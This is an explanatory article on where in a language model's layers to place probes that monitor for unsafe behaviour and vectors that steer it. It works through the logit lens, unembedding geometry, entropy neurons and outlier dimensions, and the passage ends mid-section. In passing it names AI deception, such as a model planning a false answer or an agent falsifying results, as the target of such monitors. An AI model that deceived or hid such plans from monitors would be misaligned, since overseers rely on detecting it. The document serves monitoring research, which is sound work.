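# Which layers of a language model to monitor and steer, and why the last ones differ from the middle

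## How hidden states become words, and how monitors read them

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. To get from the input text to a prediction, it computes long lists of numbers. These lists can contain information that the finished text doesn't show, such as whether a request is part of a cyberattack, or whether the model is stating something false despite having the facts to get it right. Developers train small detectors on the lists to catch unsafe behaviour, and they change the numbers during a run to alter what the model does. Google DeepMind already uses such detectors commercially on Gemini, its main language model, to catch requests for help with hacking. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the research behind them.

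A large model has dozens of layers, each of which produces its own hidden states. Those in the last few layers differ from those in the middle in size, direction and how the model uses them. Researchers disagree about why, and the disagreement matters to anyone deciding where to put a detector.

### From text to hidden states

The model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. The largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 1,600 numbers, and 48 layers (nostalgebraist, *interpreting GPT*, 2020).

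Almost all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, go through them in order. The attention part gathers information from the vectors of earlier tokens and brings it into the vector of the current one. The feed-forward part then works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their result to the vector instead of replacing it. If h(l) is the vector after layer l, the rule is

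h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

where F stands for everything the next layer computes. (The notation hides the attention step a little, since F also draws on the vectors of earlier tokens.) The vector h(l) is the token's *hidden state* after layer l. The whole sequence of hidden states for one token, from the embedding to the last layer, is the *residual stream*.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the residual stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and every layer output so far. Whatever an early layer writes therefore stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative. They saw hints that some parts of the network remove information this way.

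Some 2026 models do not use the plain sum. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with four parallel residual streams per token, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes one in which each layer receives a learned weighted mix of earlier outputs. In such models, "the hidden state after layer 20" is no longer one obvious vector, so anyone building a detector must first choose which to use. Much of the evidence on layers comes from GPT-2 and the Llama and Gemma families, which all use the plain sum.

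### From a hidden state to a word

After the last layer, two steps turn the final hidden state h(L) into a prediction:

logits = W_U Norm(h(L))

Norm is a normalisation step that brings the vector to a standard size. Ferrando and colleagues describe the two common versions. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the vector's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both then multiply each coordinate by a learned weight. Modern transformers also normalise the copy of the residual stream that enters each attention and feed-forward part, but not the stream itself, which can keep growing.

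W_U is the *unembedding*, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by the normalised state gives each token a score, called a *logit*. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The program draws the next token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

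A toy model makes this concrete. Let the hidden state have two numbers and the vocabulary three words, with these rows in the unembedding:

| Word | Row of W_U | Logit for the state (2, 1) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.72 |
| no | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0.01 |
| maybe | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.27 |

Each logit is the dot product of the state with the word's row, calculated by multiplying the numbers pairwise and adding the results. For "yes" that is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. The first coordinate of the state distinguishes "yes" from "no", and the second pushes towards "maybe".

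The table leaves out normalisation. With RMSNorm (its learned weights set to 1), the state (2, 1) shrinks to about (1.26, 0.63), which gives "yes" a probability of 0.62. The state (20, 10) shrinks to the same pair and so gives the same probabilities, whereas without normalisation it would make "yes" almost certain. The output therefore depends only on the direction of the final hidden state, not its length. Length still matters when someone adds a fixed vector to the state. Adding (−4, 0) turns (2, 1) into (−2, 1) and changes the answer to "no", but it turns (20, 10) into (16, 10), and "yes" remains the most likely answer.

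Every hidden state in the stream has the same number of coordinates, so nothing stops a researcher from applying the last two steps early. This is the *logit lens*, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020:

LogitLens(h(l)) = W_U Norm(h(l))

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the formula's result as the output the model would produce if all the remaining layers added nothing. Suppose the toy model's state one layer before the end was (0.5, 1.5), and the last layer then added (1.5, −0.5). Again without normalisation, the logit lens on the earlier state gives "maybe" a probability of 0.67 and "yes" 0.24, so the last layer changed the answer from "maybe" to "yes".

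On GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the lens usually showed sensible guesses by the middle of the network, which later layers refined. Sometimes the answer appeared much later. In a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the lens ranked the second "plasma" first only in the very last layers. nostalgebraist also warns that the activations probably contain information that no list of likely tokens would reveal. On several other models, the lens works badly even for the next token.

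That warning follows from the structure of the unembedding. If the toy state had a third number, and all three words had a weight of zero on it, that number could take any value without changing the logits, leaving normalisation aside. Real models seem to have many dimensions like this. Elhage and colleagues found that embeddings and unembeddings mostly involve a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions, which leaves the rest free for passing information between layers.

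### Probes

To find information that the logit lens misses, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a hidden state h as input and estimates whether some property is present, without altering the model. The simplest kind, a linear probe, uses a weight vector w and a constant b to compute the score w · h + b, which a squashing function usually turns into a number between 0 and 1. The idea goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network.

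A linear probe measures how well a linear classifier can read a property from a layer, not how much information the layer contains. Alain and Bengio stress that a layer can't contain more information about the input than the layer before it, since it computes everything from that layer. Yet in ResNet-50, an image network, the error of their probes fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they list, because the later layers had arranged the information so that a linear classifier could use it. (In a language model, the limit applies to the hidden states of all tokens together. A single token's state can gain information with depth, because attention brings it in from other tokens.) So a probe that fails at some layer shows that the property isn't linearly readable there, though it may still be present in another form.

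The standard way to find w is logistic regression, which adjusts the weights until the probe separates labelled examples as well as it can. A simpler method, which needs no fitting, subtracts the average hidden state of the negative examples from that of the positive ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, did this with simple true and false statements, such as sentences placing a city in a country, using hidden states from layer 15 of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The resulting *difference-of-means direction* classified about as well as logistic regression, and pushing hidden states along it had more influence on the model's answers. They attribute this to logistic regression tilting its direction away from other features that happen to overlap with truth, which can help on the training data but moves the probe off the direction the model uses.

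In the toy model, suppose true statements have an average state of (2, 1) and false ones have an average state of (−2, 1). The difference of means is (4, 0). A new state (1, 3) scores 4 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 4, which is on the "true" side of zero.

A *monitor* is any system that watches a model in use for unsafe behaviour. A probe can do this with little extra computation because the model has already computed the hidden states. In Kramár and colleagues' set-up, the probe takes the states of all the tokens in a prompt at one fixed layer "from the middle of the model" and combines them into a single score. If the score passes a threshold, the system can step in. Their best arrangement used the probe's result when its score was extreme and had a full language model check the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total. This made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone. The probes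 were less reliable under *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a probe is trained on and the data it is used on. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones until the team redesigned them.

Researchers usually grade probes by *AUROC*, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If two deceptive answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two honest ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the deceptive answer scores higher in three of the four possible deceptive-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

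A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when false alarms have to be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents and reported an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set so that only 2% of harmless turns raised an alarm, the probe caught 56.8% of the cases. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. Even a 1% false-alarm rate may be too high for a company with millions of conversations a day, so small differences in AUROC between layers deserve some caution.

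### Steering vectors

A probe's direction can also change the model's behaviour. A *steering vector* is a direction d added to the hidden state h at a chosen layer while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αd. The size of α sets the strength, and a negative α reverses the direction. With the toy direction (4, 0) and α = −1, the state (2, 1) becomes (−2, 1), and "no" now has the probability of 0.72 that "yes" had before.

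Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built their vectors from pairs of prompts that asked the same multiple-choice question but ended with different answer letters, one showing a given behaviour and the other its opposite. They averaged the difference between the two hidden states over many pairs, then added the result at every token after the user's prompt. One vector was for sycophancy, or agreeing with users to please them. They tested it with a question from a user who thought people should eat only dessert. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 called this a great idea when they added the vector at twice its size, but explained that desserts are high in sugar and fat when they subtracted it. Larger multipliers made the text worse.

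*Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that an intervention's effect depends on how the layers after it process the altered state. A vector added at a middle layer can change what those layers compute, and later tokens can pick up the change through attention. If the vector is added after the last layer, then apart from normalisation it shifts the logits by α W_U d, which favours the same words at every token.

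### Comparing hidden states

Arguments about layers often depend on how similar hidden states are to one another. The usual measure is *cosine similarity*, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. *Anisotropy* is the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of randomly chosen tokens, so a high value means the states point in roughly the same direction.

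An *outlier dimension* is a single coordinate with extreme values on most inputs. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) called the few coordinates that dominate similarity measures "rogue dimensions." In the toy model, the "yes" state (2, 1) and the "no" state (−2, 1) have a cosine similarity of −0.6. Appending the number 50 to both raises the similarity to 0.997, although the two states differ exactly as much as before.

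### What counts as late, and what counts as middle

The *last layer* is the final transformer block, whose output goes through one normalisation and then the unembedding. "Near the unembedding" has no agreed definition, but here it means roughly the last fifth of the layers (from about layer 26 in a 32-layer model), especially the last layer.

"Middle" is an even looser term. Panickssery and colleagues got their strongest steering at layer 13 of 32 (41% of the way through) in the smaller Llama 2 and at layer 14 or 15 of 40 (35–38%) in the larger one. Marks and Tegmark's layer 15 is also at 38%. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), despite its title, places the best probes in the second half of the network, yet the peak for one of its three models, Llama-3.1-8B, is near layer 14 of 32, or 44%. Layer numbers alone are no better, since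 layer 22 is 85% of the way through the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B but only 69% of the way through Llama-3.1-8B. Percentages of depth are the fairest way to compare models, though they can be off by a few points because some papers count layers from 0 and others from 1.

Anyone with full access to a model can train a probe on any of these layers, or add a vector at any of them, with about the same effort. In practice people try several and keep what works. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) describes the choice of steering layer as trial and error, with the middle as the standard starting point. Some papers give a reason for their choice. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) takes its steering vector at layer 40 so that half of the network can still act on it. That makes sense for steering, but a monitor doesn't need any layers after it, and at the end of the network it can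 read a hidden state much closer to the words the model is about to produce. Choosing a layer well therefore requires knowing what the last layers do to a hidden state that the middle ones don't.

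## The view that the last layers mainly serve the next word

One explanation is that the last layers differ because fewer parts of the network use their output. Only the final normalisation and the unembedding use the last layer's output, whereas a middle layer's output is used by the remaining layers at the same token and, through attention, at every later token. On this view, the middle layers compute whatever the model will need for the rest of the text, while the last ones turn the result into a prediction of the next word and need not keep other information organised.

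### Where the training signal comes from

In a 32-layer model, sixteen attention parts come after layer 16, and each can carry information from the state after layer 16 to later tokens. Only one comes after layer 31, and none after layer 32. Four come after layer 28, which most people would call late, so the argument applies in full only to the last state.

Training follows the same pattern. A model learns by reducing a loss at each token, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Write loss(s) for the loss at position s, and h_t(l) for the state of token t after layer l. Training adjusts the weights that produce this state according to a gradient, which adds up the effects on the current prediction and on all later ones:

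∂(total loss)/∂h_t(l) = Σ_{s ≥ t} ∂loss(s)/∂h_t(l)

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) points out that only the terms with s greater than t can train a model to compute something now for use later. For the final state, every term except s = t is zero.

Suppose a model is about to write, falsely, "The capital of Australia is Sydney". At the token "The", the next word is "capital" whether the answer will be true or false. If a middle-layer state at "The" contains the plan to lie, attention can retrieve the plan when the model reaches "is", so training can reinforce storing it there. The final state at "The" can affect only the word "capital", so training doesn't reinforce including the plan in it. A monitor for deception would ideally detect the plan at "The", before the lie appears.

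Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward whole answers, doesn't change this much, because the reward still affects the final state only through the probabilities of the tokens the model produced. Some developers train the final state to help predict several tokens ahead, and for their models "the next word" should be "the next few words".

Wu and colleagues tested how much models prepare for later tokens by training some without the s > t terms, which they call myopic training. They first built an artificial task in which preparation helps. Each position receives a random number x, and the model must output either that number or the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions. Computing sin(10x) at the current position doesn't help with the current output, but it saves a lot of computation later. When the sum was required a tenth of the time, normal training reached an error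 of 0.016 and myopic training 0.97. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.26.

The difference was much smaller on ordinary text, where GPT-2-sized models lost little from myopic training. This suggests that the features that help predict the next word are mostly the same ones that help with later words. If so, training shapes the middle and final states more similarly than the wiring implies. The gap grew with model size, though, and was no longer negligible for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, an open research model. The wiring argument is probably stronger for current models, which are far larger, but these experiments didn't test models of that size.

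### What a probe on the final state can see

The wiring also has a consequence for probes, and this one can be proved. Call the final normalised state z, and let w_i be the row of the unembedding for token i. Softmax gives that token the log-probability

log p_i = w_i · z − c

where c is the same for every token. Subtracting one token's log-probability from another's removes c:

log p_i − log p_j = (w_i − w_j) · z

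Every pair of tokens therefore gives a linear equation for the coordinates of z. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 4,096 coordinates and 32,000 tokens, so there are far more equations than unknowns. If W_U has *full column rank*, which means that any change to z changes at least one logit, the equations determine z except possibly along one direction. Moving z along that direction would change all the logits by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. There can't be two independent directions like this, because some combination of them would leave every logit unchanged, contradicting full column rank.

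z is a linear function of the log-probabilities, so the score of a linear probe on this state is too, except for the part that comes from any weight the probe puts on the hidden direction. Anyone with the complete list of next-token probabilities could compute the rest of the score without reading the model's activations.

In the toy model, the state can be recovered from the log-probabilities. The rows were (1, 0) for "yes", (−1, 0) for "no" and (0, 1) for "maybe", and the state (2, 1), again without normalisation, gives log-probabilities of −0.33, −4.33 and −1.33. The log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no" is 4, which is twice the first coordinate, so the first coordinate is 2. The log-probability of "maybe" minus that of "yes" is −1, which is the second coordinate minus the first, so the second is 1. The truth probe with weights (4, 0) gives this state a score of 8, twice the log-probability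 gap between "yes" and "no", so it measures how strongly the model prefers "yes" to "no".

The exception occurs, for example, if the rows are instead (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (0, 1). The second coordinate then shifts all three logits by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the probabilities.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this result in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* and use it to reconstruct hidden prompts. They reduce a Llama model's log-probabilities to roughly as many numbers as its hidden state has, then train a second model to guess the prompt from those numbers. Some tokens have nearly dependent rows, so to satisfy the rank condition in practice, the team chose tokens at random and used 100 more than the minimum.

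They recovered 24% of held-out prompts to Llama 2 Chat word for word from the probabilities for a single next token, and 51% with 64 tokens of output. So a final-state probe may still detect a lot, even though it has access only to the next-token distribution. That distribution contains tens of thousands of numbers, which together can reveal much about a prompt that the next word alone does not.

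The proof covers only the normalised state after the last layer. A probe could also use the length of the state before normalisation, which can't be recovered from the output. One layer earlier, a transformer block still lies between the state and the logits, and no such formula applies.

### Directions that the unembedding barely reads

A matrix can have full column rank and still be close to losing it. Suppose the row for "maybe" in the toy model shrinks from (0, 1) to (0, 0.01). Moving the state from (2, 1) to (2, 6) then changes the probability of "maybe" only from 11.8% to 12.4%. The exact log-probabilities still determine the second coordinate, but recovering it means multiplying a small difference, and any error in it, by 100. Rounding the log-probabilities to two decimals could shift the recovered value by as much as 1. A probe on the hidden state avoids this problem because its input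 contains the coordinate itself, 1 or 6.

The *singular value decomposition* of the unembedding finds these weak directions in a real model. It splits the state into perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value, which is the distance the logit vector moves when the state moves one unit in that direction. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that in GPT-2 Small, which has 768 directions, the singular values drop sharply towards zero at around the 755th, so about a dozen directions have almost no direct effect on the output.

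The last layer still uses these weak directions. Each neuron in a layer's feed-forward part adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by how active the neuron is. Stolfo and colleagues studied a group called *entropy neurons*, whose vectors are long but point almost entirely along the weak directions. That looks wasteful, because training penalises large weights.

The final normalisation explains this. Suppose the toy state has a third number, on which all three words have zero weight, and the model applies RMSNorm. The state (2, 1, 0) gives "yes" a probability of 66%, "maybe" 31% and "no" 3%. If a neuron adds 4 to the third number, the state becomes (2, 1, 4). This state is longer, so normalisation shrinks the first two numbers by more, and the probabilities become 52%, 36% and 12%. The ranking of the words is the same, but the model is less confident.

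To check that real entropy neurons work this way, Stolfo and colleagues set individual neurons to their average activity and measured the change in loss, first letting the normalisation respond and then holding its scale fixed. Fixing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed much of the effect for the six entropy neurons they picked. One of the six makes GPT-2 Small less confident when it repeats a passage it has already seen. Limiting that neuron to its earlier average cut the entropy of the predictions (how spread out the probabilities are) by up to 70%. The team found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, as well as last-layer neurons that shift predictions towards or away from the word frequencies in the training text.

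These neurons are good evidence for the view because they adjust the model's confidence in the next word and have little to do with the subject of the text. They also show that a direction can matter a lot while hardly changing the logits directly.

Weak directions can also affect the choice of word more directly. After "She poured the milk into the", a model may find "cup" and "glass" almost equally likely, so a tiny change to the difference between their logits decides which comes first. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) tested whether such differences lie along the weak directions. In ten models of up to 8 billion parameters, Xu took the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values and replaced the final state's component along them with its average over other texts. This moved the logits less than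 random changes of the same length did, but it altered the predicted probabilities several times as much on average. Between 85% and 99% of the extra change in probability fell on the two leading candidates.

The effect varied widely around the average. The replacement had a larger effect than random changes in only 47–68% of documents, depending on the model, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss. Still, these directions do have some effect on the output.

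That changes how to interpret a result that at first looks like a counterexample. In *HARP*, Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025) detected hallucinations (false answers that a model states as fact) using only the roughly 5% of final-state directions that the unembedding weights least. Their detector reached AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.93 on four question-answering datasets and two models. On two of those datasets, the same number of randomly chosen singular directions gave only 0.60 to 0.76. Hu and colleagues conclude that the low-weight directions hold the model's reasoning, which the unembedding then discards.

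If so, a final-state probe would detect something missing from the output. But these singular values are small, not zero, so the proof still applies and exact log-probabilities would contain the same signal. Xu's result also suggests a more ordinary source for the signal. These directions tend to carry the difference between the leading candidates, and a near-tie between two candidate answers is a likely sign of a hallucination.

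The two papers also partly disagree about the facts. Hu and colleagues report that removing these directions leaves the model's chosen words at their top ranks. Xu tried the same removal on Llama-3.1-8B and found that it changed the top word more often than random removals of equal length did, though with different prompts and scoring. HARP is probably best seen as a practical success, because a detector can easily use a signal that would be hard to extract from rounded probabilities. It is only weak evidence that the final state holds reasoning that never reaches the output.

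### Four stages between input and output

If the wiring argument is right, layers at different depths should do different work. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, looked for such differences in 16 models from five families, with between 124 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In their first, crude tests, they deleted one layer at a time or swapped two neighbouring layers in eight GPT-2 and Pythia models, then ran the models without retraining them.

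The models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the top token, and most of the damage came from changes to layers at the two ends. Changing the first layer ruined every model's predictions. Swapping the last two layers did similar harm in some models, though the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. In the middle, swapping two layers hurt less than deleting one, which suggests that the exact order of the middle layers isn't very important.

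Combining these tests with other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose four stages:

| Stage | What the layers do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join fragments into words and names | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens, and deletions do severe damage |
| Feature engineering | Build up features of meaning | Probes for word meaning improve, while the logit lens shows no confident prediction |
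| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Prediction neurons appear and the logit lens becomes more certain |
| Residual sharpening | Narrow down the candidates | Suppression neurons dominate and feed-forward outputs grow |

The last two stages depend on classifying neurons by their direct effect on each token's logit, which is calculated by multiplying the neuron's output vector by the unembedding. A *prediction neuron* strongly raises the logits of a few tokens, and a *suppression neuron* strongly lowers the logits of a few. Both have little effect on most other tokens. In the toy model, a neuron that adds (0, 1) would promote "maybe", and one that adds (0, −1) would suppress it.

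Prediction neurons begin to appear around the middle of the network and are most common at about 85% of depth. In roughly the last tenth, they become rarer and suppression neurons outnumber them. How common both types are differs a lot between models. In the best Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer can be prediction neurons and 25% suppression neurons, which is five to eight times the density in GPT-2.

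Lad and colleagues also tested whether these neurons work together in groups. They trained probes on 32 of them in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". The best single neurons were suppression neurons, which did about as well as the model's own predictions, and probes that combined several prediction neurons did better. To test sharpening, the team ran a block of five layers twice. Repeating a block from the second half of the network made the final predictions more certain than repeating an earlier one, and repeating layers around 80–90% of the way through the network improved benchmark scores.

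All this fits the view well, but the neuron counts are less independent as evidence than they seem. The method recognises neurons only by their direct effect on the logits, so a middle-layer neuron that writes something for layer 20 to use doesn't count as either type. The counts do show where layers start to write in terms of output words. Lad and colleagues also warn that the boundaries are approximate, that several stages can share a layer, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern.

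Looped models offer another test because they run the same layers several times before producing a word, so a layer's position no longer determines its distance from the output. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) studied four such models in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* and found that the stages usually repeat within each loop.

The clearest case is Ouro, a 1.4-billion-parameter model that loops its whole stack. The logit lens gives good answers at the end of each loop, becomes less accurate in the early layers of the next, and recovers in the later ones. Part of each loop therefore moves the state back out of the form that suits next-token prediction. A version of Llama converted to looping doesn't need this step, because it loops only the middle layers and has separate layers afterwards for the final stage. Both results suggest that a state ready for the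 unembedding is a poor starting point for further computation. One of the four models, Huginn, didn't match the stages of any ordinary model, which Blayney and colleagues attribute to the fact that it normalises the residual stream at every layer.

### Whether earlier content survives

The main objection is that a specialised last layer need not erase information from earlier layers. Layers only add to the residual stream, so a plan to lie that is present in the middle layers is still present after the last one unless a later layer cancels it.

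Lad and colleagues describe the last stage as removing features that are no longer needed, but they don't measure that directly. A suppression neuron lowers the logits of certain words. For example, adding (0, −1) to the toy state (2, 1) removes its support for "maybe" and leaves any third number unchanged. The neuron counts, the certainty of the predictions and the size of the feed-forward outputs don't show whether a feature like "this request is about malware" has been removed.

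Does training give the model a reason to remove such a feature? For the final normalised state, the gradient of the loss has a simple form:

∂loss/∂z = Σ_i p_i w_i − w_next

This gradient is the average row of the unembedding, weighted by the predicted probabilities, minus the row of the token that actually came next. In the toy model, if the state is (2, 1) and the next word is "maybe", the gradient is (0.71, −0.73), and training pushes the state the opposite way, towards "maybe" and away from "yes". The gradient is always a weighted sum of unembedding rows, so if all the words have zero weight on a third coordinate, the gradient there is zero too. Training then doesn't reward keeping what is in that coordinate, but it doesn't reward deleting it either, apart from its effect on normalisation. The lack of a reward for keeping information therefore doesn't imply that the information is gone.

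For example, in Wu and colleagues' artificial task, the model computes the sine of the current number at each position for later positions to use. The sine isn't useful to the second and final layer at that position, but probes still find it in the final state, along with other leftover content from earlier layers. Only the unembedding removes this content. The model was tiny and had few things to store in its 128 coordinates, so there was little need to remove leftovers earlier. Its output was also a single number, so almost every direction in the final state has no effect on it. In a language model with tens of thousands of output tokens, leftover content is much more likely to affect some token's logit.

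Models do sometimes erase internal information before predicting the next word. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) found an example in Llama 2. An attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention over the tokens so far, even when none of them is relevant. Models learn to put the excess on the first token, which then acts as an *attention sink*. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, an early feed-forward block makes this possible by writing a very large vector at the first token, almost entirely in the 5% of directions that the unembedding reads least. The vector stays there through most of the network, until the last few layers erase it and write the prediction for the next word instead.

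The timing is what we would expect from the wiring argument, since later tokens use the vector and it disappears when few attention parts remain. The model probably erases it because, after normalisation, a huge vector in weak directions would shrink everything else and flatten the prediction, as the entropy neuron does on a much smaller scale in the toy example. But the first token is very unusual, and the vectors for most content are nowhere near as large.

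In Ouro, applying the logit lens to the state at the end of a loop gives usable answers to questions, and the next loop can continue from the same state. A state can therefore suit the unembedding and also hold other useful content. However, training favors keeping that content in Ouro because the next loop depends on it, whereas no loop follows the last layer of an ordinary model.

An ordinary model probably falls somewhere in between. Its late layers have to remove content that would spoil the next-word prediction, but content that doesn't interfere can stay by default. At a word like "The", a plan to lie could easily be content that doesn't interfere. A probe at the last layer would then still have to distinguish the plan from everything the late layers have added, in a state where a few coordinates may be far larger than all the others.

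## The view that a few extreme coordinates create the difference

In the last layers of some models, the hidden states of unrelated words point in almost the same direction. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured this effect, called anisotropy, in the 12-layer GPT-2 and two other models. In GPT-2, the average similarity between random words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to close to 1 in the last layer.

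A few outlier dimensions could make all the states in the last layers look nearly identical, even if their other coordinates differ a lot. On this view, the last layers still hold much the same content as the middle ones, but the extreme coordinates obscure it when raw vectors are compared. That would be less worrying for a probe near the output than states that really are nearly identical, which would leave it few differences to detect.

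### Splitting the similarity by coordinate

Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by breaking anisotropy into parts. For n random pairs of tokens (x_k, y_k), their estimate at layer l is

A(l) = (1/n) Σ_k cos(h_l(x_k), h_l(y_k))

A cosine similarity is itself a sum with one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σ_i u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The contribution of coordinate i is its term averaged over all the pairs, and the contributions add up to A(l). If a small model has 768 coordinates and they all contribute equally, each supplies about 0.13% of the total.

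The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a dot product of 100 and each has a length of √101, so their cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99. All of that similarity comes from the first coordinate. Subtracting the shared 10 leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which have a similarity of 0. The distance between the vectors is √2 both before and after the subtraction, so none of the difference between them is lost.

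Timkey and van Schijndel applied the split to GPT-2, XLNet, BERT and RoBERTa, which all have 12 layers and 768 coordinates. GPT-2 and XLNet predict tokens one after another, while BERT and RoBERTa fill in missing words. They drew 500,000 pairs from 85,000 tokens of English Wikipedia. In layer 11 of XLNet, the average similarity was 0.98, and a single coordinate accounted for 99.6% of it. In XLNet's final layer, the top coordinate averaged 180 and the others averaged about −0.08. In GPT-2's final layer, the top three coordinates accounted for 97% of the average similarity. In Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, no coordinate accounted for more than about 3%. When they removed five coordinates, average similarity was at most 0.25 in every layer of all four transformers.

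A high average would be harmless if the extreme coordinates had the same value on every token, because they would raise all similarities by about the same amount and leave the ranking of pairs unchanged. So Timkey and van Schijndel also removed the top coordinates, recomputed the similarity of every pair, and checked how well the new values predicted the old ones. In GPT-2's final layer, the similarities without the top three of the 768 coordinates explained only 23% of the variance in the originals, so those three coordinates mostly determined which tokens counted as similar.

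Their results for all layers also allow a comparison between the middle and the end:

| Model | Average similarity, layer 6 → 12 | Share from top three coordinates, layer 6 → 12 | Variance explained without them, layer 6 → 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.49 → 0.89 | 74% → 97% | 68% → 23% |
| XLNet | 0.51 → 0.88 | 91% → 98% | 47% → 2% |
| BERT | 0.38 → 0.37 | 80% → 70% | 34% → 21% |
| RoBERTa | 0.68 → 0.75 | 96% → 95% | 24% → 30% |

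GPT-2 and XLNet fit the view well. BERT and RoBERTa fit it poorly, because a few coordinates already dominate their middle layers and the last layer isn't much different. Current chatbots generate text more like GPT-2 than like the other three models, which is some reason to give its result more weight, but two small models are weak evidence about last layers in general.

### What standardisation restores

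The simplest repair is to *standardise* the hidden states. For each coordinate, subtract its average μ_i over a large sample of text and divide by its standard deviation σ_i:

z_i = (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i

Every coordinate then has an average of 0 and a typical size of 1, so none can dominate.

To test whether standardising the hidden states recovers useful information, Timkey and van Schijndel used 4,577 word pairs that people had rated for similarity. They averaged each word's hidden states over 200 to 500 sentences, then checked whether cosine similarity ranked the pairs as people did. In earlier studies, the match with human ratings had worsened in late layers, and some had concluded that those layers specialise and lose general information. With standardised states, the late layers matched the ratings about as well as the intermediate ones, and sometimes better.

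Subtracting the average was not enough in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the extreme coordinates also vary a lot from token to token. Suppose the first coordinate averages 10 with a standard deviation of 5, and two states are (15, 1, 0) and (5, 1, 0). Subtracting the 10 gives (5, 1, 0) and (−5, 1, 0), whose similarity is −0.92 even though they differ only in the first coordinate. Dividing that coordinate by 5 raises the similarity to 0. In a real model, which has hundreds of other coordinates, the first would then hardly affect the similarity.

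This is the best evidence for the view, but it only concerns word meanings. Averaging over hundreds of sentences keeps what is stable about a word and removes what is particular to one sentence. Monitoring depends on information about the particular sentence, such as whether this request is part of an attack. The last layer could preserve the meaning of "password" and still lose information about why someone is asking for one.

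### Outlier dimensions that favour common words

If the extreme coordinates only distorted measurement, the model should work just as well without them. Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measured the change in the predicted probabilities with KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominated similarity hardly changed the predictions. BERT showed a milder mismatch between the coordinates' influence on similarity and their influence on predictions.

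Results differ for newer and larger models. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model 50,000 passages of 100 words from Wikipedia and recorded the last layer's state just before the next word. They called a value extreme if its absolute size was in the top 1% across all coordinates and passages. They called a coordinate an outlier dimension if its median value was extreme, which requires extreme values on about half the passages or more.

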